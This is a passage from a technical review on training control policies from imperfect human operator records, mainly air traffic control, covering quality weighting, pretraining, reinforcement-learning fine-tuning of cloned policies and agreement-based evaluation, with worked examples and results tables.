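Known bad examples can also help. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) extends DWBC with a second classifier, trained on undesirable demonstrations, and subtracts its score from the first classifier's. The flights removed from the Swedish dataset because of incident reports could supply such demonstrations. But most of the instructions given to a flight involved in an incident were probably sound, so someone would have to mark the ones that weren't.

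### Separate examples of safe and efficient control

Few recordings are the best in every respect. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two small trusted sets, one of safe but possibly slow demonstrations and one of efficient but possibly unsafe ones, along with a large mixed set. The method copies the efficient demonstrations only where the actions also resemble something in the safe set. A classifier scores this resemblance, with the cut-off set so that about 1% of the safe examples would fail. The policy then learns by weighted cloning.

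Seo and colleagues tested it on 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations in each trusted set. It stayed within the safety limit on 31 tasks, and on 19 of those no other safe method did better. A version of DWBC stayed within the limit on only seven tasks. A version of DemoDICE stayed within it on 32 but was the best safe method on only nine, because it also copied the slowness of the safe demonstrations.

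In a trial with a real mobile robot, one person drove 114 runs by joystick. Ten fast and ten cautious runs from these formed the trusted sets. The new method reached the goal in all ten test runs, in about 17 seconds each, and never came too close to an obstacle. Cloning the cautious runs alone succeeded in eight of ten test runs and took 36 seconds. The difference in success could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time is clear. The method's mathematical safety guarantee covers an idealised policy, not the one that weighted cloning produces.

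This approach suits control rooms, which have competing aims. Controllers could work the same simulated traffic twice, once with instructions to be extra cautious and once with instructions to keep delay as low as possible. Those instructions would serve as the labels, so nobody would have to grade individual decisions.

### Rankings, filters and repairs

Judges who can't put a number on a recording may still be able to say which of two is better. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is to give each recording a score, S, and assume that

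P(A is judged better than B) = e^(S_A) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

A difference of 1 in the score then means that judges prefer the higher-scoring recording about 73% of the time. If S is the sum of scores for individual decisions, a network can learn those scores from many comparisons. A policy that maximises them may outperform every recorded operator, but it would then rely on scores for behaviour that no judge has seen, and training it usually requires a simulator. Comparisons also show only relative quality. If both controllers left BAW123 too low, the judges can still pick the less bad recording, but their choice doesn't show that both were poor.

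A ranking can also be used to filter out the worst records. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier robot research in which removing the lowest-quality demonstrations significantly improved the policy. It also mentions indicators that need no judges, such as the length of a robot's path and how jerky its movements are, though researchers tested these only on fairly simple tasks. The equivalents for air traffic would be extra miles flown and instructions per flight, but filtering on them would be risky because a skilled controller with difficult traffic may have worse figures than a mediocre one on a quiet night.

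*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most existing methods account for quality only coarsely, for example by giving a whole recording one weight. A controller's two-hour session might contain a hundred good instructions and one serious mistake. A single weight for the session either keeps the mistake or discounts the good instructions.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries to look for mistakes within a robot demonstration, because a retry is evidence that the previous attempt failed. In air traffic control, a second turn soon after the first might also mean that the first one failed. But in the Swedish repetition study, most solutions with several commands seemed to follow a single plan, so a rule that treated every second command as a repair would have been wrong more often than right.

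### Estimating each operator's skill

A log that identifies the controller provides some information about quality, but only with a further assumption. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that operator i follows the best policy with some probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks one of the K available actions at random:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K

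The skill ρᵢ(s) depends on the situation, so one controller can be good at sequencing arrivals and another at crossing traffic. Training adjusts π* and all the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every skill is 1, the method is the same as ordinary cloning. The method with learned skills outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, on grid worlds, robot tasks and chess endgames.

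Choosing the most common action also removes random errors, but skill estimation gives more weight to the operators who make fewer of them. This weighting can make the result worse when operators share an error. Suppose there are four possible actions, and six of ten controllers follow a bad habit while the other four take a better action. If the model assumes the habit is optimal, it must treat four choices as random, which has probability (1/4)⁴. If it assumes the better action is optimal, it must treat six choices as random, which has probability (1/4)⁶. The records are therefore 16 times as likely under the first assumption, so the model rates the four better controllers as unskilled.

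*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all operators draw on the same good and the same poor behaviour in different proportions, instead of assuming that errors are random. A classifier learns to predict which operator made each decision. If operator A acts well 80% of the time and operator B 40% of the time, and both contribute equally to the records, a good decision comes from A with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. For a poor decision, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. The classifier's output therefore separates good decisions from poor ones.

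The method can't determine which kind of decision is the good one. If A acted well only 20% of the time and B 60%, the same two groups of decisions would appear with the labels swapped. This is a small version of the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert about at least one decision.

On simulated control tasks, their method performed about as well as methods trained only on the good data, even when each demonstrator acted well just 5% to 15% of the time. But they set these proportions themselves, so the main assumption held. Real controllers also differ in style and in the sectors they work. If A usually turns flights and B usually holds climbs, the classifier will probably separate turns from holds. The expert's answer would then label one of two sound techniques as poor. The method also refines its policy by practising,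 which in air traffic control would require a simulator.

### When the actions themselves are missing

Some records lack both the action and any judgement of its quality, and learning from them requires different methods. CODA, for example, had about 14 hours without an action log for every hour with one. Some trusted-set methods are unsuitable for such records. DWBC, for instance, requires the trusted operators' actions, according to *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023).

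One option is to infer the action from its effect. A designer trains an inverse dynamics model on the logged hours to estimate

q(a | situation before, situation after)

and applies it to the rest. If a flight's heading changes from 090 to 110 degrees, the model infers a 20-degree right turn. The policy must not receive the later situation as an input, because it won't have it in use.

Even a fairly accurate model of this kind can add many false labels when actions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows contain an instruction, and the model detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then adds 90 correct instruction labels and 99 false ones.

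The designer can also train a policy on the logged hours to predict the action from the earlier situation alone, then treat its predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels add no evidence about what happened in the unlogged hours, and they can overrepresent the actions the model predicts as most likely. If controllers turned right in 60% of the logged cases and the designer always uses the most likely action as the pseudo-label, right turns will make up about 97% of the combined CODA hours.

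At best, both methods recover what the controller did. If the controller left BAW123 too low for too long, even a perfect inverse dynamics model only recovers that mistake, and cloning then copies it. The unlogged tracks may be more useful for self-supervised pretraining, which doesn't need action labels.

Pseudo-labels are safer when something else checks the result. Chen, Bose and Zhang (2025), in *Physics-Informed Gradient Estimation for Accelerating Deep Learning based AC-OPF*, train a network to set generators so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost. A conventional solver finds the best settings for a small share of the demand patterns, and a simple regression predicts them for the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions may be neither optimal nor even feasible. They use them mainly to give training a reasonable start, then add the generation cost and a penalty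 for breaking the grid's limits:

loss = penalty for broken limits + w₁ × generation cost + w₂ × distance from the pseudo-label

In tests on four model grids, the network consistently found feasible and nearly optimal settings. The grid's equations provided the information about quality that the pseudo-labels lacked.

### A grid model that outperformed its teacher

A simulator can also supply that judgement for every action the teacher could have taken. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, trained neural networks to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated grid by changing connections at substations. The networks learned to copy an algorithm, not a human dispatcher. Whenever a line exceeded 90% of its capacity, the algorithm simulated each of 2,030 actions for one five-minute step and chose the one that left the lowest load on the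 busiest line.

Ordinary cloning would keep only the chosen action. Hassouna and colleagues kept the results for all of them and turned them into soft labels, which spread the weight over several acceptable actions:

label(a) = exp((1 − ρ_a) / τ) / Σ_b exp((1 − ρ_b) / τ)

Here ρ_a is the load on the busiest line after action a, as a share of its capacity, and τ is 0.01. If three actions leave the busiest line at 80%, 81% and 90%, their labels are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. These labels train the network to treat the first two actions as almost equally good, whereas a hard label would give the second the same value as the third.

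The networks were tested on 52 simulated weeks, each repeated with 20 random variations. A score of 0 means performing the same as doing nothing, and 80 means avoiding a blackout in every scenario. A graph neural network has a structure that follows the connections of the grid.

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm that served as the expert | 37.9 |
| Ordinary network, hard labels | 37.5 |
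| Ordinary network, soft labels | 40.7 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.3 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.8 |
| Graph network, soft labels and extra checks for line failures | 44.4 |

The best version, which simulated possible line failures before each action, scored 17% higher than the expert. Without those simulations, the gain was about 16%. In use, all the versions with soft labels also simulated their preferred actions and took one only if it worked. The networks with hard labels seem to have used this check too but only matched the expert, so the soft labels probably account for most of the gain.

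Hassouna and colleagues think the networks learned which actions work in many situations, while the expert always chose whatever looked best for the next five minutes. They compare the soft labels to the grades of Wu and colleagues. The extra information came from simulating the 2,029 actions that the expert rejected each time. A dispatcher's log contains no such simulations, and the share of dispatchers who chose each action can't replace them, because an action chosen out of shared habit would also have a high share.

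A designer working with recorded human decisions would have to simulate the alternatives afterwards. In the conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, a simulator could score every turn and level change by separation, delay and fuel, once someone had decided how much each matters. The simulator would also need the information the controller had. Without the information from the telephone call about the military area, it would score the direct route highest even on days when the area was active.

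## Pretraining on operator records and improving the policy afterwards

A designer can use tracks that have no action log, such as most of CODA's, to train a model on how traffic moves. This is one form of pretraining. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task, such as choosing which instruction to give.

In the other form, the designer first clones the operators, then has the cloned policy practise against a stated objective. Pretraining on operator records mainly reduces the local data and computing time needed. The resulting policy can act better than the operators, but only if the objective and the practice environment are good enough.

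### Filling gaps in recorded traffic

Self-supervised pretraining hides part of each record and trains a model to restore it, so the hidden part serves as the label. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by filling in missing words. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Based Transfer Learning for Data-Driven Air Traffic Applications*, did the same with flights arriving at South Korean airports in 2019. Their main data came from Incheon, the country's largest airport. They divided the Incheon data into 48,655 traffic scenes of up to ten minutes, containing about 418,000 tracks. In each scene they hid two minutes of one flight and trained their model, MA-BERT, to restore the missing positions from the rest of that flight and from the other aircraft.

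When the researchers trained every model from scratch, including the other aircraft in MA-BERT's input made its errors on average 16% lower than those of an ordinary BERT given one flight at a time.

They then moved the pretrained model to Gimpo, which shares some waypoints with Incheon, and to Gimhae, which is far away and operates very differently. Fine-tuning with all the local data barely changed the errors in predicted position, but it cut the average error in arrival time at Gimhae from 93 to 87 seconds. The larger gain was in computing time, since training models for all three airports took 25.85 hours, including the pretraining, instead of 60.50.

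The table shows what happened with less local data.

| Model and share of local training data | Gimpo, arrival time | Gimpo, horizontal position | Gimhae, arrival time | Gimhae, horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-BERT from scratch, 100% | 46 s | 0.48 miles | 93 s | 0.66 miles |
| LSTM from scratch, 100% | 64 s | 0.62 miles | 122 s | 0.75 miles |
| Pretrained MA-BERT, 40% | 53 s | 0.55 miles | 111 s | 0.77 miles |
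| Pretrained MA-BERT, 20% | 62 s | 0.61 miles | 156 s | 0.85 miles |

Deng, Choi and colleagues conclude that 20% of the local data is enough for the pretrained model to perform comparably to the older models. This is true at Gimpo, but at Gimhae its arrival times were clearly worse. They also didn't train MA-BERT from scratch on the same 20%, so it is hard to know how much the pretraining contributed.

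A later European study gives stronger evidence that pretraining can replace most of the local data. In *Learning to Land Anywhere*, Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate realistic landings, first on about 19,000 landings at Zürich and then on landings at Dublin. They compared the shapes of generated and real paths using a distance that allows for differences in timing, where lower is better. A model trained from scratch on all the Dublin data scored 29.1, while the pretrained model scored 23.2 with only 5% of that data, or about 1,000 landings at most. With no Dublin data, the pretrained model scored 118.2, so it still needed some local landings.

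Brusset and colleagues hid points in aircraft tracks around San Francisco and trained a network to restore the changes from one point to the next. They then trained the system to assign similar codes to a radio message and the track of the aircraft it addressed, and different codes to mismatched pairs. One use they propose is flagging flights that did not follow an instruction. The model looks like a useful starting point for a designer with few logged commands, because it has already learned to connect phrases with manoeuvres.

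None of this training evaluates whether an action was good. Deng, Choi and colleagues describe MA-BERT as learning controllers' decisions, but its only input is positions, and it learns to fill in missing ones with what usually happened. If controllers usually left BAW123 too low for too long, the model will fill a gap in its track with positions that are too low. That is the correct prediction, but it would be a mistake to use it as advice.

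The labels in the next stage therefore determine whether the model can outperform its teacher. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) study pretraining for problems such as pricing and stock control. They point out that a model trained only on the output of one decision algorithm will at best imitate that algorithm. They instead use the best action as the label, which they can calculate because they generate the problems themselves. The best action is harder to calculate for a busy sector, but a policy may find better actions by trial and error.

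### From a clone to a better policy

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Clone the operators. The result, π_clone, is the reference policy.
2. State the objective as a reward, such as −1 for each minute of delay and −1,000 for a loss of separation.
3. Let the policy control traffic in a simulator and record what follows.
4. Estimate the value of each action, V(a), which is the total reward expected after it.
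5. Raise the probability of actions with higher values, but charge the policy for moving away from the clone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then test the policy in situations held back from training.

For a single situation, step 5 looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) V(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_clone(a)]

The first sum is the expected value. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ. The setting β is the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective is

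π_new(a) = π_clone(a) × exp(V(a) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper on robots that learn from practice, quote this as a well-known result. It follows from rewriting the objective as

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_new(a)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second is smallest when π equals π_new. Only differences in value matter, because the change in Z cancels any constant added to every V(a).

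Suppose 95% of controllers hold BAW123 down until AEU666 has passed, while 5% turn AEU666 and clear BAW123 to climb. Suppose also that the turn is better by 1 unit of reward. At β = 0.5, the turn's weight is 0.05 × e² = 0.37, against 0.95 for holding BAW123 down, so the turn's new probability is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.95), or 28%. The table gives other cases with the same advantage of 1.

| Probability in the clone | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
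|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the clone never takes an action, the action's probability stays at zero however good it is. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same practical effect. If the clone takes an action once in a million decisions, the practice runs will hardly ever include it, so nobody will learn its value.

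Some designs exclude actions outright. The driving system in *AXE* (2026) chooses from 8,192 paths made by clustering recorded driving, so it can't make a tight U-turn, whatever the reward. A designer could give every permitted action a small starting probability, but then training would rely on the simulator alone to identify the dangerous ones.

### Trusting the operators or the objective

Because β has the same units as the reward, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *AXE* uses a β of 0.02 and *Apollo World* (2026), another driving project, uses 0.3. Without the scales of their rewards, those numbers don't show which policy stays closer to its human drivers.

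The formula raises an action's probability by the same amount whether its estimated advantage is real or an error. Suppose an action is bad, so only 5% of controllers take it, but the simulator wrongly rates it as better by 1. Its probability also rises to 89% at β = 0.2. Lowering β therefore removes the operators' good judgement as quickly as it removes their habits.

The military area from the earlier example shows how an incomplete simulator can make the policy worse. The clone routes 25% of flights around the area, whether or not the area is active. Suppose the designer's simulator leaves out the area and penalizes the detour by 1. Practice then reduces the share of flights that detour to 4% at β = 0.5 and to 0.2% at β = 0.2. On active days, the improved policy therefore sends even more flights through the area than the clone, which was already unsafe.

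Now suppose the simulator activates the area on a quarter of days and gives a penalty of 20 for entering it while it is active. The average penalty is 5 for going straight and 1 for turning, so turning is better by 4. At β = 0.5, the policy now turns 99.9% of flights, a cautious rule it could not learn from cloning.

So practice can correct for hidden context as well as for bad habits, but only if someone knows about the context and puts it in the simulator. The designer also has to choose the figure of 20, and if they derive it from the same controllers' judgements, the reward can reintroduce the biases those controllers share. A separate safety constraint can rule out the worst actions but doesn't determine the choice among the rest.

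### Learning from deliberately poor demonstrations

In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how far learning by trial and error can make up for poor demonstrations. They simulated a small local grid with solar panels, a wind turbine, a diesel generator, a battery and a cooling system, and aimed to minimise the cost of diesel and of power traded with the main grid.

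An optimisation program, rather than human operators, produced the demonstrations. For some sets, the researchers forced the program to produce plans that cost 10%, 20% or 30% more than the best one. The plans that cost 20% more did not use the battery, and those that cost 30% more also ran the diesel generator when grid power was cheap. These flaws resemble a habit that every operator shares, because they appear throughout a set of demonstrations.

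The researchers first trained the policy to copy the plans, using one month of data. They then trained it with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the next month in a simplified simulator and on two more months in a more accurate simulator that stood in for the real grid. They tested it on a fifth month. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, but the researchers added no explicit penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, so many small updates could still take it far from the plans.

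During training, cloned policies alone earned less reward than reinforcement learning from scratch, even when they were cloned from the best plans. Cloned policies that were trained further with reinforcement learning did better than both at every level of demonstration quality. Training first in the simplified simulator improved the policy's initial and final performance in the accurate one, but too many rounds risked overfitting the policy to the simplifications.

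On the test month, the best version, which had learned from the undegraded plans, cost £724 (6.57%) more than a plan made with perfect knowledge of the future. The policy that learned from plans costing 20% more still beat a conventional planner that looked three hours ahead. That policy probably learned to use the battery, although the plans it learned from never used it.

This is good evidence that practice can overcome a shared habit when the objective is right. The experiment used the same cost formula for practice and testing, so it couldn't show the effect of a wrong objective. Real dispatchers also make different mistakes than an artificially handicapped solver does. Some of their apparent extra cost may come from caution about events that the simulation leaves out.

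### Driving with imitation and a reward

Driving research has larger sets of human records. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, collected by the self-driving company Waymo. They did not clone first and tune afterwards. Their method trains on both goals together:

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions

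The simple reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the policy learned the rest of good driving by imitation. The imitation term and the reward both guide the policy in situations like the recorded ones, but imitation provides little guidance in unfamiliar situations, so the policy relies mainly on the reward there.

The researchers tested the policies on ten-second scenes in a simulator and counted a failure if the car hit something or left the road. They also trained a classifier to predict which scenes were likely to cause a collision or near miss, and used it to pick the hardest 1%. All the methods in the table trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator during training and rewards it for resembling the human drivers.

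| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed less than half as often as cloning. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method and covered more distance. The reward didn't include progress, so a policy could reduce its risk by driving a shorter distance. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably further without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the results worse.

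The simulator replayed the other traffic from the recordings, so those vehicles did not react to the car. Of 40 sampled failures by the combined policy, 15 happened because a replayed vehicle ran into a car that was no longer where the human driver had been. Closed-loop imitation had 6 such failures in a sample of 40. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases, so the simulator may have overstated the combined policy's failures. More realistic simulated drivers would help. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues fine-tune models of other road users by reinforcement learning and report a better collision rate.

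Newer systems combine imitation and reward in several ways. *Apollo World* adds reinforcement learning because its supervised training doesn't directly penalise collisions. It also penalises the policy for diverging from a frozen earlier version of itself, and it keeps two imitation terms so that the driving stays consistent with the recordings. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the pretrained model's planned path and speed as a base and learns a correction to them.

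Staying close to recorded driving helps less in situations the human drivers never reached. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Once its car leaves the human's path, the recording no longer matches the car's position, timing or surrounding traffic. In those situations, training therefore uses the recording only to determine where the car should sit within the lane. Removing a block of extra imitation examples raised the driving score slightly, by 0.033.

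Any behavior the reward doesn't cover has to come from imitation or another rule. The Waymo policy learned to obey traffic lights only by copying drivers, and one of the 40 sampled failures was a collision after running a red light. *AXE* scores possible paths for collisions, staying on the road, progress and resemblance to human driving. But the labels its planner learned from don't include the state of the traffic lights, so the car can run a red light.

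Human corrections can improve a clone more than a stated objective does. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a deployed driving system on moments when a human took over from it. In five kinds of difficult scene, the original system succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30%, and a method designed for imperfect takeovers raised it to 81.60%. Tuning with predefined objectives was slightly better when the car met predictable oncoming traffic, but it helped little in the other kinds of scene, probably because a formula for avoiding collisions covers few of the ways road users interact.

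The computation required is a further obstacle. *OPTED* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning needs very many trial steps, and that a camera-based car needs newly rendered images for each one. It proposes using a teacher that needs no images to label the situations the policy reaches, as in DAgger. A simulator for air traffic control would mostly need positions and plans, so each step should take much less computation.

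### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The clearest gains outside simulators come from robots. Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence began with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. People then demonstrated a particular task, such as folding laundry or making espresso. After that, the robot practised on its own, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

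A second network learned from the results to predict how many more steps the robot needed to finish, with a large penalty for failure. If an action improved the outlook by more than a set threshold, it received the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy trained on all the actions together with their labels. In use, it always receives the label "positive". By Bayes' rule,

π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

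This is the same calculation as weighting records by experts' grades, except that the grades come from results. An action that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the robot's attempts still has zero probability.

On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, not the people who gave them. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50% without human corrections. In box assembly, output fell after the first round of practice and doubled after the second.

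Practice could also remove a specific fault. The fine-tuned policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. The equivalent for a policy trained on controllers' decisions would be to practise on conflicts that bring out one known bad habit, such as leaving climbing flights too low.

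The method still partly assumes that operators act optimally, because it labels every human correction "positive". Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality when they interrupt a robot. In their view, corrections mainly help with large mistakes, and the robot's own attempts refine details such as speed.

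Other projects have found similar gains with fewer demonstrations. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot learned four tasks from 40 to 200 demonstrations each and succeeded 43.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, raised this to 75.1%. *RL Token* (2026) starts from one to ten hours of demonstrations per task. The robot could already connect an Ethernet cable, and practice made it faster at this without lowering its success rate.

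A newer model from the π series uses poor demonstrations without any practice, but someone has to supply information about each recording. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model receives this information along with the recording, so that lower-quality data improves the model instead of degrading it.

### What practice adds, and what it needs

Practising in a simulator takes a policy into situations that skilled operators avoided, where it can learn recoveries that are missing from the recordings. Practice can also reduce the need for new demonstrations. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) reproduced expert pilots' aerobatic manoeuvres in 56 simulated flights of an F-16. They then transferred the cloned policy to another aircraft using a single pilot demonstration,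 and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to a heavier aircraft without new demonstrations.

A good starting policy matters because random trials in a complex task rarely succeed. A policy that gave random instructions to fifteen flights would lose separation almost at once and learn little about handling traffic well. A policy cloned from operator records starts out handling traffic mostly sensibly and can learn by comparing sensible alternatives.

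Rare hazards remain difficult at every stage. In the Dublin study, the diffusion model still had trouble with landings from infrequent directions, such as the south-west, even after fine-tuning on all the local data. Deng, Zhou and colleagues did not address rare extreme events on their grid, but they suggest adding them to the demonstrations, the simulator and the tests.

Training only on the hardest cases can make a policy worse at handling them. When Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest 1% of scenes instead of the hardest 10%, cloning's failure rate on the hardest test scenes rose from 5.79% to 7.66%, and the combined method's rose from 2.59% to 3.61%. The smaller set had 40,000 scenes instead of 400,000, and cloning in particular needs many examples to learn ordinary good driving.

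A simulator can make a known hazard more frequent than it is in real operations. If a pilot follows an instruction meant for another flight once in 10,000 flights, 100,000 realistic practice flights will contain only about ten examples, but a designer can easily add thousands more. This works only for hazards somebody has thought of. Cloning and practice won't prepare the policy for a hazard that is missing from both the recordings and the simulator.

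The successes so far also come from tasks where people can easily agree on what counts as a good result, such as a folded shirt, a lower energy bill or a drive without a collision. Good air traffic control is harder to define, which is why the NATS researchers relied on instructors' judgement. Instructors could also score simulated sessions, and those scores could serve as a reward. Training a policy on this reward could remove habits that the instructors recognise as bad, but it would not discourage bad habits that the instructors share.

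## Testing a model trained on operator decisions

Researchers usually first test a cloned policy by comparing its choices with records held back from training. The resulting agreement rate takes little computation, and researchers report it even for systems meant to improve on the operators. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses several such measures for a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One is the probability that the model assigns to the treatment the clinician actually gave. The paper takes a low probability to mean that the clinician's choice was poor according to the model, but the model could just as well be wrong.

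The agreement rate is too strict because it penalises safe alternatives. If the controller turned AEU666 and the model holds BAW123 below it, the test marks the model wrong even though both solutions work. The rate is also too lenient because it rewards copied mistakes. In the stop-sign records, a car that rolled through every sign would agree with the drivers 62% of the time, and a car that always stopped would agree only 38%. Where most moments need no action, as in CODA's data, a model can score above 97% while missing most of the actions.

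### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose that in a certain conflict 70% of controllers hold BAW123 down and 30% turn AEU666. Two controllers picked at random both hold with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both turn with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. If a model holds with probability q, its expected agreement with a controller is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, at 70%, so no model can do better on average. A model that samples from the controllers' probabilities gets 58%. A model that always turns AEU666 gets 30%, even if that turn is the better solution.

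A model can agree with controllers more often than they agree with one another just by picking the most common action, even if it is no more skilled than they are.

Over many situations, the ceiling is the average share of the most common action in each. If controllers all agree in half of the situations and split 70 to 30 in the rest, the ceiling is 85%. An agreement rate of 80% would then be close to the best possible, but mediocre if the ceiling were 99%.

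The ceiling also depends on the model's input. If the 70–30 split arises because each controller has a fixed style, adding the controller's identity to the input raises the ceiling to 100%. Estimating the ceiling requires several decisions in the same situation, which simulators can provide but ordinary logs can't. A designer without a simulator could at least ask instructors to judge a sample of the cases where the model and the controller disagreed, without telling them which action was the model's.

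### A grid model with 76% accuracy

Running the model in a simulator shows which of its disagreements with the recorded decisions matter. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, did this with a simulated grid of 14 substations. They trained a neural network to copy two rule-based programs that relieve overloaded lines by changing connections at substations. One, a greedy program, picks the action that leaves the lowest load on the busiest line. The other, a more cautious program, also simulates the failure of individual lines and gives priority to actions that would keep the grid stable after such a failure.

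On held-out examples, the network chose the same action as the programs 76.4% of the time. The examples came only from moments when a line was near or above its limit, so easy moments did not inflate the figure. The table shows the results when each controller ran the grid for a day at a time.

| Controller | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Average computing time |
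|---|---|---|---|
| No actions at all | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Greedy program | 99.73% | 81.79% | 0.68 s |
| Cautious program | 100% | 92.39% | 4.7 s |
| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with each action checked in simulation | 98.95% | 89.62% | 0.01 s |
| Checked network, with the cautious program taking over at high loads | 99.97% | 95.17% | 0.09 s |

The network disagreed with the programs it learned from on nearly a quarter of the test examples but completed 96% of days, so many of the disagreements must have been harmless. Some were probably also unavoidable. The network's accuracy was 93% on examples where the most similar recorded situation had the same action, and 44% where it had a different one. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the programs' simulations used forecasts that were missing from the network's input, which would make this a case of hidden context.

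However, a few disagreements were disastrous, because a single bad action sometimes made the network fail the whole day. Completing 96.27% of days means a failure about every 27 days, which no grid company would accept. Checking each action in simulation first reduced this to about one failure every 95 days. Both versions use the same network with the same 76.4% accuracy, so no one could have predicted the difference from that figure.

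With unplanned outages, the last version in the table outperformed both programs. De Jong and colleagues think the network's tendency to choose common actions helped, because an action that works in many situations tends to leave the grid in a robust state. The result may not hold for networks trained to imitate human dispatchers, who are less consistent than programs. The simulated grid was also small, and its connections returned to their normal layout every morning.

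### Copying eight controllers

Models can reproduce human controllers' choices accurately too, at least in simple conflicts. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a realistic simulation of a sector near Singapore. The controllers had distinct styles, especially in which way and how far they turned an aircraft. Their solutions also depended on how close the conflict was to the sector boundary and which aircraft would reach the crossing point first.

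Guleria then trained a chain of models, each predicting one part of the solution. Some were trained to copy a single controller and others to copy the group. Their predictions matched the controllers' choice of which aircraft to manoeuvre in more than 92.7% of test cases. The average error was below 5.3 nautical miles for the manoeuvre's starting point and below 5.3 degrees for the heading.

These results show that the controllers' strategies were regular enough for a model to learn from a modest amount of data. But in a conflict between two aircraft, guessing which one the controller chose would be right about half the time, and a simple rule based on which aircraft arrives first might do much better. An airliner at 450 knots covers 5.3 miles in about 42 seconds, which is within the variation in timing that some controllers showed in the Swedish repetition test. A heading error of 5.3 degrees,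 however, shifts an aircraft sideways by about 2.8 miles after 30 miles of flight. Whether that is harmless depends on how much margin the controller left, which an average error doesn't show.

An earlier version of the work, *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (2021), reports accuracies of 95.1% and 93.7% in predicting the choice of aircraft on two sets of solutions. Its errors in predicting where the manoeuvre began were only 0.38 and 0.52 miles, so timing seems to have been harder to predict in the later data.

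Guleria also added random noise to the data, and the models stayed accurate with up to 7.5% noise. This suggests they can tolerate slightly wrong positions or speeds, but it doesn't test them on unfamiliar traffic or on situations their own errors create.

In another exercise, controllers chose solutions that matched their own strategies in over 70% of scenarios. Guleria concludes that controllers are more likely to accept advice in their own style. But a controller with a bad habit may well choose advice that reflects it.

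### Personal, group and optimised advice

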